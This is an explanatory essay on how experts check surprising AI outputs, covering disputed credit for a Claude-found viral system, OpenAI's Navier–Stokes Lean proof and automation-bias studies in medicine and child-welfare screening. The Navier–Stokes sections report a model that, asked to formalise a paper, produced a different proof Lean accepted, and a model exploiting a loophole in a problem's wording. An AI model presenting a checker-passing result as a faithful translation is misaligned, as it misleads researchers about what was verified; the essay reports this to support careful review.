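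Anthropic said that it knew of no published work describing the system, but Mestre said that his team had recognised the repeats and the second protein more than a year earlier. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, said that he and others had been talking to Mestre about these systems for years. Anthropic and Mestre could both be right, because specialists can know about a finding before it is published. The patent filing needs to be checked separately, because it could contain an earlier description of more than the enzymes.

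The third and hardest question is whether Anthropic trained later models on what Mestre had shared, as he worries it did. Anthropic replied that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. The New York Times reviewed messages, figures and other material that seem to show Claude was extensively involved in Mestre's research. This supports his account of what he shared, but it cannot show what happened to the information afterwards.

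Mestre accepts that it could be a coincidence, but he doubts it because the agents found jumbotrons quickly, even though they are rare and their repeats are hard to tell from random DNA. His team had also analysed the same 2022 data. That overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who wanted to know whether the virus uses its repeats would look for data on its RNA, and there may be few datasets to choose from. Amodei also said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system, so several groups may have been close to the same idea. Neither side made anything public in September that establishes whether Mestre's work helped the model.

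### Tracing where a model's answer came from

Earlier work can reach a model by several routes, and ruling out one does not rule out the others.

| Route | Anthropic's position | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on users' conversations | Denies it | An outside auditor searches the training data for passages from Mestre's drafts |
| Staff reading users' conversations | Says its molecular biology team has no access | Records of who opened the conversations |
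| Training on public documents, such as patent filings | Knows of no published description of the system | Specialists read the filings and related papers for any mention of the repeats |
| Prompts, or searches during the run | Describes its direction as high-level | The exact prompts and complete logs from all the agents |

In Yoon and colleagues' session transcripts, the agent finds the repeats by examining the DNA directly. The researchers connect this to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. The transcripts would look different if the agent had copied the answer from a web page. But they don't rule out help from training, because a model that had seen the answer there could still write out every step.

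An outsider with no access to the training data could quiz the model with its search tools turned off. Suppose a draft contains 20 arbitrary details, such as sample numbers, that nobody could work out from public data. The tester mixes each one with nine made-up alternatives and asks the model to pick the real one. A model that was not trained on the draft should get about two right. The chance of getting 12 or more right by guessing is less than one in ten million. The tester should also try the quiz on a draft that never left its author's computer. If the model does well on that one too, the made-up answers are too easy to spot.

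A low score would prove less, because a model might learn the general idea that jumbo phages are worth searching without being able to reproduce any details. A more direct test is to train two copies of a model, one with the suspect documents and one without, and compare how often each finds the repeats. Sun and colleagues did this with strong cyclones. Training two copies of a model as large as Claude would be extremely expensive, and the testers would have to run each copy many times, because a single search could succeed or fail by chance.

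Using an old version of Claude would be cheaper, but it would have to date from before Mestre shared his drafts. His team has used Anthropic's models for about three years, almost as long as the models have been on sale. A version that old would probably fail because it wasn't capable enough, regardless of what it had seen.

Whether Claude had help matters to a laboratory considering the agents for its own search, but it doesn't affect whether the repeats exist. If Mestre's drafts helped the model, its success is a poor guide to how well it would do on viruses that nobody has studied, in the same way that leakage made the cancer classifiers look better than they were.

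### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said that its agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers and forecasters use to describe moving fluids. For a fluid whose density is constant and set to 1, the main equation is

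∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, t is time, ν is the viscosity (internal friction), p is the pressure and f is any force from outside, such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a small portion of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so the equations would stop describing real fluids if a blow-up occurred.

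OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a flow that does blow up. It starts from rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, while its energy stays finite. The outside force has an important part in the proof. A mathematician can choose a flow first and then rearrange the equation to find the force that would produce it:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p

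If the velocity grows without limit, the terms on the right generally do too, and so does the force. But the rules require a smooth force, so the difficult part is finding a flow in which these terms cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

OpenAI used about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model, which produced a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took 17 more hours to write and check a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports the company's estimate that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

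### What a Lean check guarantees

In Lean, the author writes a theorem as a line of code and its proof as more code. A small program then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the basic axioms or something already proved, and rejects the proof if any step does not. An author can leave a gap by typing the keyword "sorry" or adding an extra axiom, but a reader can search for both. If the proof passes without them, it doesn't matter that a language model wrote it or that thousands of attempts failed first.

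Lean cannot check that the theorem means what people think it means. For example, when Lean subtracts using the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, the answer never falls below zero, so it accepts a proof that 2 − 3 = 0. Someone who used these numbers to write a claim about debts could get a valid proof of a statement that is false in the sense they intended. A person who knows the subject therefore has to read the formal statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

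OpenAI arranged a check of this kind for a later result. On 26 October it announced a proof of part of another Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked whether the Lean version, about a million lines long, matched the problem. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. They also wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page readable proof.

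Mathematicians' confidence in the Navier–Stokes result has a similar basis, the Lean check, according to Quanta Magazine. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is correct but have learned very little from the 166-page paper. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

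### Whether it was the right problem

The Clay Institute's problem has four versions. A and B state that the flow always stays smooth, while C and D state that it can break down. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. Version C allows an outside force, and Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof unambiguously solves the problem as the mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote it for the institute in 2000.

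But most specialists had been thinking about a fluid with no outside force, where any blow-up must come from the fluid itself. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the Clay problem is settled but the main problem for the equations is still open. On 18 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's blow-up disappears if the force is removed, and that its method cannot be extended to the problem with no force.

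OpenAI says its staff gave different versions of the problem, including C and D, to different groups of agents. People had therefore already pointed the agents towards the loophole that Howlett says the model found and exploited. Diego Córdoba, who developed the underlying method with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, defends the use of a force by arguing that every known fluid is subject to one. His argument supports the use of forces like gravity better than the use of this one, which has to fit the flow exactly and resembles nothing in nature.

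The official wording did not match the question specialists most wanted answered. Inspecting the code could not have revealed this, but fluid dynamicists could have pointed it out before the agents started.

### Whether the paper matches the code

OpenAI published a readable paper and Lean code, and described the code as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that Lean had not checked the paper.

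They first demonstrated the problem on a school-level theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 the product equals −1 and the expression equals 1. They asked the model to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, although the argument they had asked the model to translate was wrong.

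In the Navier–Stokes proof, one of their two examples is an estimate of how large the derivatives of a certain function can be. To control m derivatives of the result, the paper assumes a bound on m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the code assumes a bound on m + 5 and so proves a weaker result. The paper's argument leads to a sum whose terms shrink like inverse cubes, while the terms in the code's sum shrink like inverse fourth powers. Both sums are finite in two dimensions, so the paper's step looks sound, but Lean has not checked it.

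The other example comes from the part of the proof that shows two solutions must be the same. The paper and the code use different arguments to limit the effect of pressure and reach different inequalities. The code's inequality includes an extra quantity that measures how sharply the velocity changes from place to place, and the paper's inequality does not follow from it.

Bastounis and colleagues explain how this happens. Using the paper as a guide, the model revises its code until Lean accepts it. Any valid proof counts as success, whether or not it follows the paper. If the paper contains an error, the model has to depart from it to succeed.

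The team that found the mismatch between the formula and the code does not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen, who led the work, thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI has confirmed the mismatch and that the team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice it.

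The theorem is therefore as secure as before, but the paper is less reliable. A mathematician who borrows an estimate from the paper for another proof may be relying on a step that Lean never checked. Bastounis and colleagues want such papers to go through the same peer review as any other. Having a model translate the code back into English would not remove the need for review, because someone would have to check the translation.

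Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer can guarantee a faithful translation in every case. Resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No program can always do that. This result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out checking one particular paper with a model's help, as the researchers did.

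### Buckmaster's questions

On 7 September, a day before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a related proof. They used AI and the method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa to produce a blow-up in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Their blow-up also needs an outside force.

Buckmaster asked how OpenAI had gone further so quickly. According to Scientific American, he alleges that OpenAI took on the proof after learning of the method he and Alpöge were using. OpenAI denies this. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a wider worry about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

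OpenAI says it began its project partly because it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. It later realised that the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had in fact solved the Euler problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, although it considers this unlikely. Anthropic denied any training on users' conversations.

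OpenAI points out that the proofs differ significantly and that its own Euler result, unlike theirs, needs no outside force. These differences make copying unlikely, but they don't rule out a hint about which approach to try. The agents may also have found that approach legitimately, because they could read a stored copy of the internet and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been developing their method for several years. Lean checks a proof the same way wherever the idea came from, so only the training data and the agents' logs could distinguish between these possibilities.

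On 21 September OpenAI announced an independent advisory group of mathematicians to help review and release new results. NPR reports that the group will have no say in how fast the company pursues them.

On 20 November, with the dispute about credit still unsettled, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. If they are right, they have solved what Silvestre called the main problem, and by a different method from OpenAI's, since the September proof showed that OpenAI's could not be extended that far. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* adds that nobody outside their team had checked the claim.

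### Refuting what specialists believe

Mathematicians already doubted that the Navier–Stokes equations always behave well, so OpenAI's proof did not overturn a settled belief. But its announcement of 26 October included a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had long assumed was true. The hypothesis concerns a standard problem in computer science, in which a program must find yes-or-no values for many variables that satisfy a long list of conditions. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables, whatever method the program uses. OpenAI released the model's output so that experts could start to work out what it meant, but the disproof remains unconfirmed until they have checked it.

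A much older machine refutation persuaded people easily. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that at least five fifth powers are needed to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer search, with no learning involved, to find four:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides of the equation equal 61,917,364,224. Anyone can confirm this with pencil and paper, and the claim is too short to misread. A refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis cannot be so simple, because it has to prove that a method is fast for every possible number of variables. Timing a program on examples would not show how it behaves on larger ones. Specialists will have to check the proof, or get a Lean version and confirm that its formal statement contradicts the hypothesis.

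## How staff respond to a score they doubt

The team that compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its code needed two weeks to find the mismatch. Staff who use a model in their daily work may have minutes for each case, and nobody has marked which outputs need checking. They may accept the model's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, an error called automation bias, or they may override advice that is correct.

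### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A screener takes each call and decides whether a social worker should investigate the family. In August 2016 the county gave its screeners a tool that uses public records, such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history, to estimate the risk that the authorities will remove each child from home and the risk that someone will call the hotline about the child again. The tool turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the screener the highest score for any child in the call. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

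Some of the scores were wrong because a technical fault made the live database return zeros for values that were not zero (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). The tool could therefore treat a family with several earlier welfare cases as having none. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. The researchers recalculated the score the tool should have shown, called the correct score here, and compared both scores with what the screeners did. They excluded calls that the county has to investigate by law, such as those about sexual abuse, leaving 11,802.

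| Calls | Share that screeners sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All calls | about 45% |
| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls labelled mandatory in error | 57% |
| Shown score 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Shown score 11–15, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |

Screeners turned down a third of the calls labelled mandatory, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. They turned down 43% of the calls that were given this label by mistake. They were also about twice as likely to investigate a call with a middling score if the score was too low.

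The social workers' findings give these choices some support. Among investigated calls with a shown score of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low and for 15% of the others. But opening a case is also a human judgement, and it can happen only after a screener has passed the call on. Nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the calls that screeners didn't pass on, just as nobody had test results for the emergency patients whom doctors left untested.

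### What the screeners' decisions can show

A screener who never looked at the tool could produce much of the same pattern. Calls about high-risk families tend to sound worrying and involve long records, so this screener would investigate more of them whatever score was displayed. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that anyone recognised a wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues answer part of this objection by showing that the tool changed decisions. Before it was introduced, screeners investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such calls, while the overall investigation rate stayed the same.

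After the launch, screeners investigated calls that should have had the label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. If the score made no difference to these calls, it is hard to see how it raised their investigation rate from 58% to 71%. Using the tool may have taught screeners to read the records more closely. Another possible explanation is that the fault, which replaced real counts with zeros, distorted scores most for families with long records. Screeners could still read those records in the county's data system, so the largest errors may have been the easiest to make up for.

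Screeners seem to have found it harder to correct scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they treated an inflated score much like a correct score of the same size. They also sent 57% of the wrongly labelled calls for investigation. Working out how many families were investigated unnecessarily because of the error would require the investigation rate for calls with the same correct scores and no label. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study that found a different imbalance among Maryland judges given sentencing recommendations that were wrong because of human error. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Experts may be much better at catching errors in one direction than in the other.

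De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the conditions at the hotline, so their explanation for the screeners' success is partly informed guesswork. They mainly credit the screeners' access to the call and to the correct records. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and people hired later might not know how to judge a call without a score.

Screeners' good decisions on individual cases did not repair the software, because a screener could set aside a score that didn't fit the family without suspecting that the database was returning zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score. But they add that screeners might instead have trusted the display and stopped reading the original records, which would have made their decisions worse.

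### Three radiology departments

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is based on ten months of observing 40 radiologists at an American teaching hospital. They worked in three departments, which used separate AI tools to look for lung cancer, look for breast cancer and estimate the maturity of children's bones. In all three, radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result. The tools gave no reasons for their results, which differed from the radiologist's opinion in most cases.

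Only the lung radiologists regularly investigated disagreements with the tool. When it marked a spot they had not, they enlarged the area, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the CT scan, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. One radiologist found three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. The radiologists often changed their minds after these checks, and they felt more certain even when they overruled the tool.

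The breast radiologists usually looked at the tool's marks briefly and dismissed them. Each radiologist assessed more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each patient. They said the tool marked many harmless spots, and one told the researchers, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it." Their response was reasonable given the frequent false alarms, but it meant they could also dismiss a correct mark.

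Time pressure explains less in the children's department, where a radiologist might do only seven or eight bone assessments a day among other work. The radiologists there had a single X-ray of the hand and a textbook with one standard image for each year of age. The tool gave more precise answers than the textbook, such as "11 years 8 months". When the radiologists disagreed with the tool, they could only recheck the same X-ray and textbook, and they rarely changed their opinion.

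The three departments had similar attitudes to new technology, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways, so enthusiasm and experience do not explain the difference. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that it came from how much the tool could reduce a radiologist's uncertainty, how much time the radiologist had, and how much other evidence there was to examine. With only three departments, they could not separate these factors. They also had no long-term results for the patients, so nobody knows whether the lung radiologists' extra work made their diagnoses more accurate, and these radiologists may still have accepted some false alarms.

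### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias more directly by deliberately including wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

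Wrong advice may mislead staff even when they don't think it came from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers presented some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate whichever source they thought it had.

Language models add a complication because they give fluent reasons for their wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using such models and evaluating their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers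 had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). These scores are averages over all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

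The trial compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. Anyone who makes sensible use of a helpful source will do worse when it is wrong, so part of the 14 points is the loss of good help. Showing that wrong advice does harm requires a baseline of how well people do alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that included this baseline, and wrong recommendations lowered their accuracy significantly below it.

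It is also unclear whether fluent explanations make matters worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. There is some evidence that explanations don't protect people from bad advice. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

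### Both errors in one study

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often physicians accepted wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They could then change their answers after seeing those of CORA, a language-model system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

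The study's counts can be rearranged to show what happened to each combination of answers.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they failed to adopt the correct answer in 61 of 171 decisions (36%). When they were right and CORA was wrong, they gave up the correct answer in 17 of 48 (35%). The two error rates were similar, but physicians lost more correct answers by wrongly rejecting CORA's because CORA was usually right. They would have scored 87.5% by accepting every CORA answer, more than they achieved by using their judgement, and 94% by always choosing correctly between their own answer and CORA's.

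Physicians changed their answer more often when they thought at least one citation supported CORA's. Among decisions they had first got wrong, they adopted CORA's correct answer in 77% when they saw support and 34% when they did not. When CORA was wrong, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions with apparent support and 2 of 25 without it. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign them at random and the physicians rated the support themselves. A physician already persuaded by a wrong answer might have judged its citations more generously.

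### Experts who reject correct advice

Physicians in the other experiments also gained less from good advice than they could have. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that these physicians had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without the model, and that the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians may have missed some of this benefit because they asked the model poor questions, not because they refused to believe its answers.

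*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment in which Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI's probability estimates and told them the estimates were well calibrated. Many radiologists still overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own, and the AI did not improve their performance on average.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that these radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and overlooked how much it depended on the same information as their own opinion. If a radiologist and a model both suspect pneumonia because of the same shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent signs would be. A radiologist who ignores this overlap will be too confident when the model agrees, even if they give it too little weight when it disagrees.

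Doctors may be less suggestible in a working clinic than in an experiment. At the Dutch hospital described earlier, doctors almost never changed treatment after seeing an accurate risk score. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared notes written by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two groups of notes apart, which is evidence against wholesale copying from the chatbot. But this comparison could easily miss a few wrong suggestions that physicians accepted.

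### Information the model lacks

The hotline screeners had another source of facts about the case, which the physicians in most of the experiments lacked. They could hear the caller and read the correct records when the tool had used zeros. In the trial with planted ChatGPT errors, the physicians worked from written cases. They could consult other medical resources but could not examine the patient or order a test, so they mostly had to weigh their own medical knowledge against a persuasive argument. Similarly, the lung radiologists had a detailed scan to search, while their colleagues in the children's department had one X-ray.

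This fits a finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to a machine more the harder it is to check its answer independently. It also fits Papin's experience forecasting Hurricane Melissa, when an aircraft's measurements helped him reject a wrong track forecast but he had no comparable evidence that the intensity forecasts were right.

A warning from other models might be a substitute. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval,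 1.4 to 13.9).

Planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to detect because a person put them there. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share the errors they make on their own. The traffic light could then show green for an error that all the models share, and physicians could trust that error more as a result. A trial that used only errors the model had made on its own would test the traffic light better.

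### Judging the case before seeing the output

People often suggest that experts write down their own opinion before they see the model's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse, using 70 clinicians and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Clinicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who gave their own answers first scored 75% with conventional resources, then 82% after seeing the model's analysis.

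Clinicians who judged first and those who saw the model's analysis first did not differ significantly overall, although the trial was too small to detect a modest difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the analysis first did 8.9% better. So there was no sign that judging first improves average scores. But the researchers had not planted errors, and a method that makes people slower to accept advice will look worse when most of the advice is good.

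When staff judge a case before consulting the model, reviewers can check whether the model made their answers better or worse. Among the clinicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the model and fell in 12. Everyone at the radiology departments also judged first, but this did not lead the breast or bone radiologists to examine the tool's results seriously.

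The order can also influence the model. Clinicians who judged first typed their answers into the system, which was supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, the model's analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model had gone first. A clinician could mistake this agreement for confirmation when the model was partly repeating its input. To get an independent second opinion, the clinician would have to keep their own diagnoses out of that input.

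### Time and feedback

Workload affects whether a reviewer can use the available information. The physicians in the planted-error trial had about 12 minutes per case, and Everett and colleagues recorded averages of 10 to 11. The breast radiologists had less than three. The experiments show that automation bias can occur even when people have far more time than many do at work. More time helps only if it lets reviewers look at further evidence, as the lung radiologists did.

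Careful review also costs money because it takes staff time. In all three radiology departments, the tools added work even to simple cases, because they produced a result for every patient and the radiologist had to deal with each disagreement. A hospital that buys a tool to save time, and cuts the time allowed per patient, removes the conditions that made careful review possible in the lung department.

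Feedback might improve both kinds of decision, but neither the hotline study nor the radiology study tested it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) notes that physicians often never learn how their diagnoses turned out. They therefore can't tell whether advice they rejected was correct, whereas hurricane forecasters find out within days.

Staff who hear only about the model's failures may start to reject good advice. Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues shows that people rely on an algorithm less after watching it repeat a mistake, and that some prefer human judgement even when they know the algorithm is more accurate. Staff would need to know both how their overrides turned out and how often accepting the advice would have been right.

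Agreement between staff and a model is not a substitute for this feedback. In *How and What Can Humans Learn from Being in the Loop?*, Abdel-Karim, Pfeuffer and colleagues (2020) gave a lung specialist a model's diagnoses for 20 X-rays that he had already assessed. He reconsidered some of his answers, and he and the model then agreed more often. Moving towards the model was usually a good idea because the researchers had mostly chosen X-rays on which it did well, but moving towards a faulty model would be automation bias.

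### When a reviewer is the only safeguard

CORA gave the wrong answer in 92 of the 736 decisions in the dermatology study, and the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those, about a third. In almost half of the 92, the physician had been wrong before seeing CORA's answer, and none of these physicians found the right one afterwards. Training them to resist bad advice would not have helped in those cases, because they had not started with a correct answer.

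These proportions come from multiple-choice questions and would differ elsewhere, but in any setting a reviewer can catch an error only if something about it looks wrong to them. A low risk score for someone with asthma can provoke an objection, but a plausible wrong diagnosis with a relevant-looking citation may not. No radiologist can see that a model has inferred a patient's race from an X-ray. A second reviewer with the same training and information would help with slips of attention but much less with errors that both are likely to miss.

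Each override protects an individual family, but someone also has to review overrides together, because a pattern can point to a fault that affects hundreds. If the county had seen that screeners kept investigating families with long records despite low scores, it would have had a reason to check how the tool used those records. This works only where staff have the authority to disagree with a score and doing so doesn't take so much extra effort that they give up.

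Because people and models have worked so poorly together, some researchers would divide the cases between them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* reports that Agarwal and colleagues recommended giving many cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* describes a similar plan in which AI handles routine cases and radiologists take the ambiguous or critical ones. Dividing cases this way could save time and avoid automation bias, and the dermatology study's results suggest that it could also improve average accuracy.

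Using the model to decide which cases are routine is risky because its confident errors never reach a person who might question them. At the hotline, such a system could have treated a family's missing history as zeros, given the call a low score and closed it without a screener seeing the records.

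## A checking procedure drawn from the cases, and who does each part

A reviewer with a few minutes for each case can reject a wrong output but will rarely find its cause. That takes a separate investigation, and the earlier cases help show which tests are worth running and in what order.

### The cases side by side

| Surprising output | Who objected | Cause found | Test that decided it | Verdict |
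|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia | Physicians on the project | Probably treatment or admission decisions, but unproven | None: the records had no patients at home | Unsafe for deciding whom to send home |
| Traces of microbes identify most cancers | Researchers who reanalysed the data | Human DNA counted as bacterial, and a faulty adjustment of the counts | Classifiers still worked on counts that had all been zero | Artefact |
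| Knee X-rays show who avoids beer | The researchers, who chose an absurd target | Probably cues to the clinic, sex and other traits | The prediction was itself a negative control | Shortcut |
| Knee X-rays explain much of the racial gap in pain | Researchers who had looked for causes outside the knee | Probably damage that the standard grade misses | Training without Black patients | Partly supported |
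| Chest X-rays reveal a patient's race | Radiologists | Machine settings explain part of it | Images from other hospitals | Real signal, unsafe for diagnosis |
| Doctors test the wrong patients for heart attacks | Doctors, through their decisions | Doctors may overlook many weak signs of risk | Test results, and a comparison of shifts | Strong for needless tests, unproven for missed patients |
| Hurricane Melissa will hit Hispaniola, and later reach Category 5 | The forecaster on duty | Wind shear kept the storm off the first track | The storm itself | Model wrong on the track, right on the strength |
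| A virus has unusual repeats beside an enzyme gene | A biologist who said he had found them first | The repeats are in the virus's DNA | Public DNA and RNA data | Real, but with no known function |
| The equations for fluids can break down | Specialists who had another version in mind | An outside force that the official wording allows | A computer check of the proof | Proof accepted, for a version many specialists cared less about |
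| Some families have a low risk of child abuse | Hotline screeners | A database that returned zeros | Recalculating the scores | Software fault |

Most of the tests that settled these disputes were designed to check a particular suspicion, such as that the adjusted microbe counts contained the answer. Scores on held-out data didn't settle any of the disputes.

How quickly outcomes arrive affects which test is practical. Forecasters could score a new model against the old ones for a season, but where outcomes take years, most checking has to use existing records.

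The team cannot settle the dispute by collecting more records of the same kind if people's earlier decisions shaped the labels, as in the asthma, heart attack and hotline cases. It has to find similar cases in which people decided differently, as the heart attack study did by comparing shifts.

Researchers could check the cancer classifiers and the formal proof without new data, but existing data don't show what the viral repeats do or whether asthmatics with pneumonia would be safe at home.

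### Steps that need no new data

The procedure has nine steps, ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive so that a team can discard most artefacts before spending much.

The expert and the developer first write their disagreement as a statement that data could disprove. "Asthma protects people" is too vague, but "Among pneumonia patients whom doctors send home, those with asthma die no more often than the others" specifies the patients, the decision and the outcome. It also makes clear that records from hospital patients cannot answer the question. Before the test, the expert writes down the result they expect, how likely they think the finding is to be real, and what would change their mind. Otherwise, they could easily explain the result to fit what they already believed.

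Next, the developer freezes the model and the data by saving dated copies of both, along with the code and any cut-off that turns a score into a decision. Developers who keep adjusting a model while they test it are making many attempts and reporting the best. Frozen copies also let outsiders look for faults that the team missed.

The third step is to reproduce the result, preferably with a developer who did not build the model. This developer should independently recalculate some of the disputed scores from the raw records. Rerunning the same code is not enough, because Kapoor and Narayanan count a finding as irreproducible if a bug changes it, even when the code gives the same number every time. Recalculating scores from the raw records would have revealed the false zeros at the child-abuse hotline.

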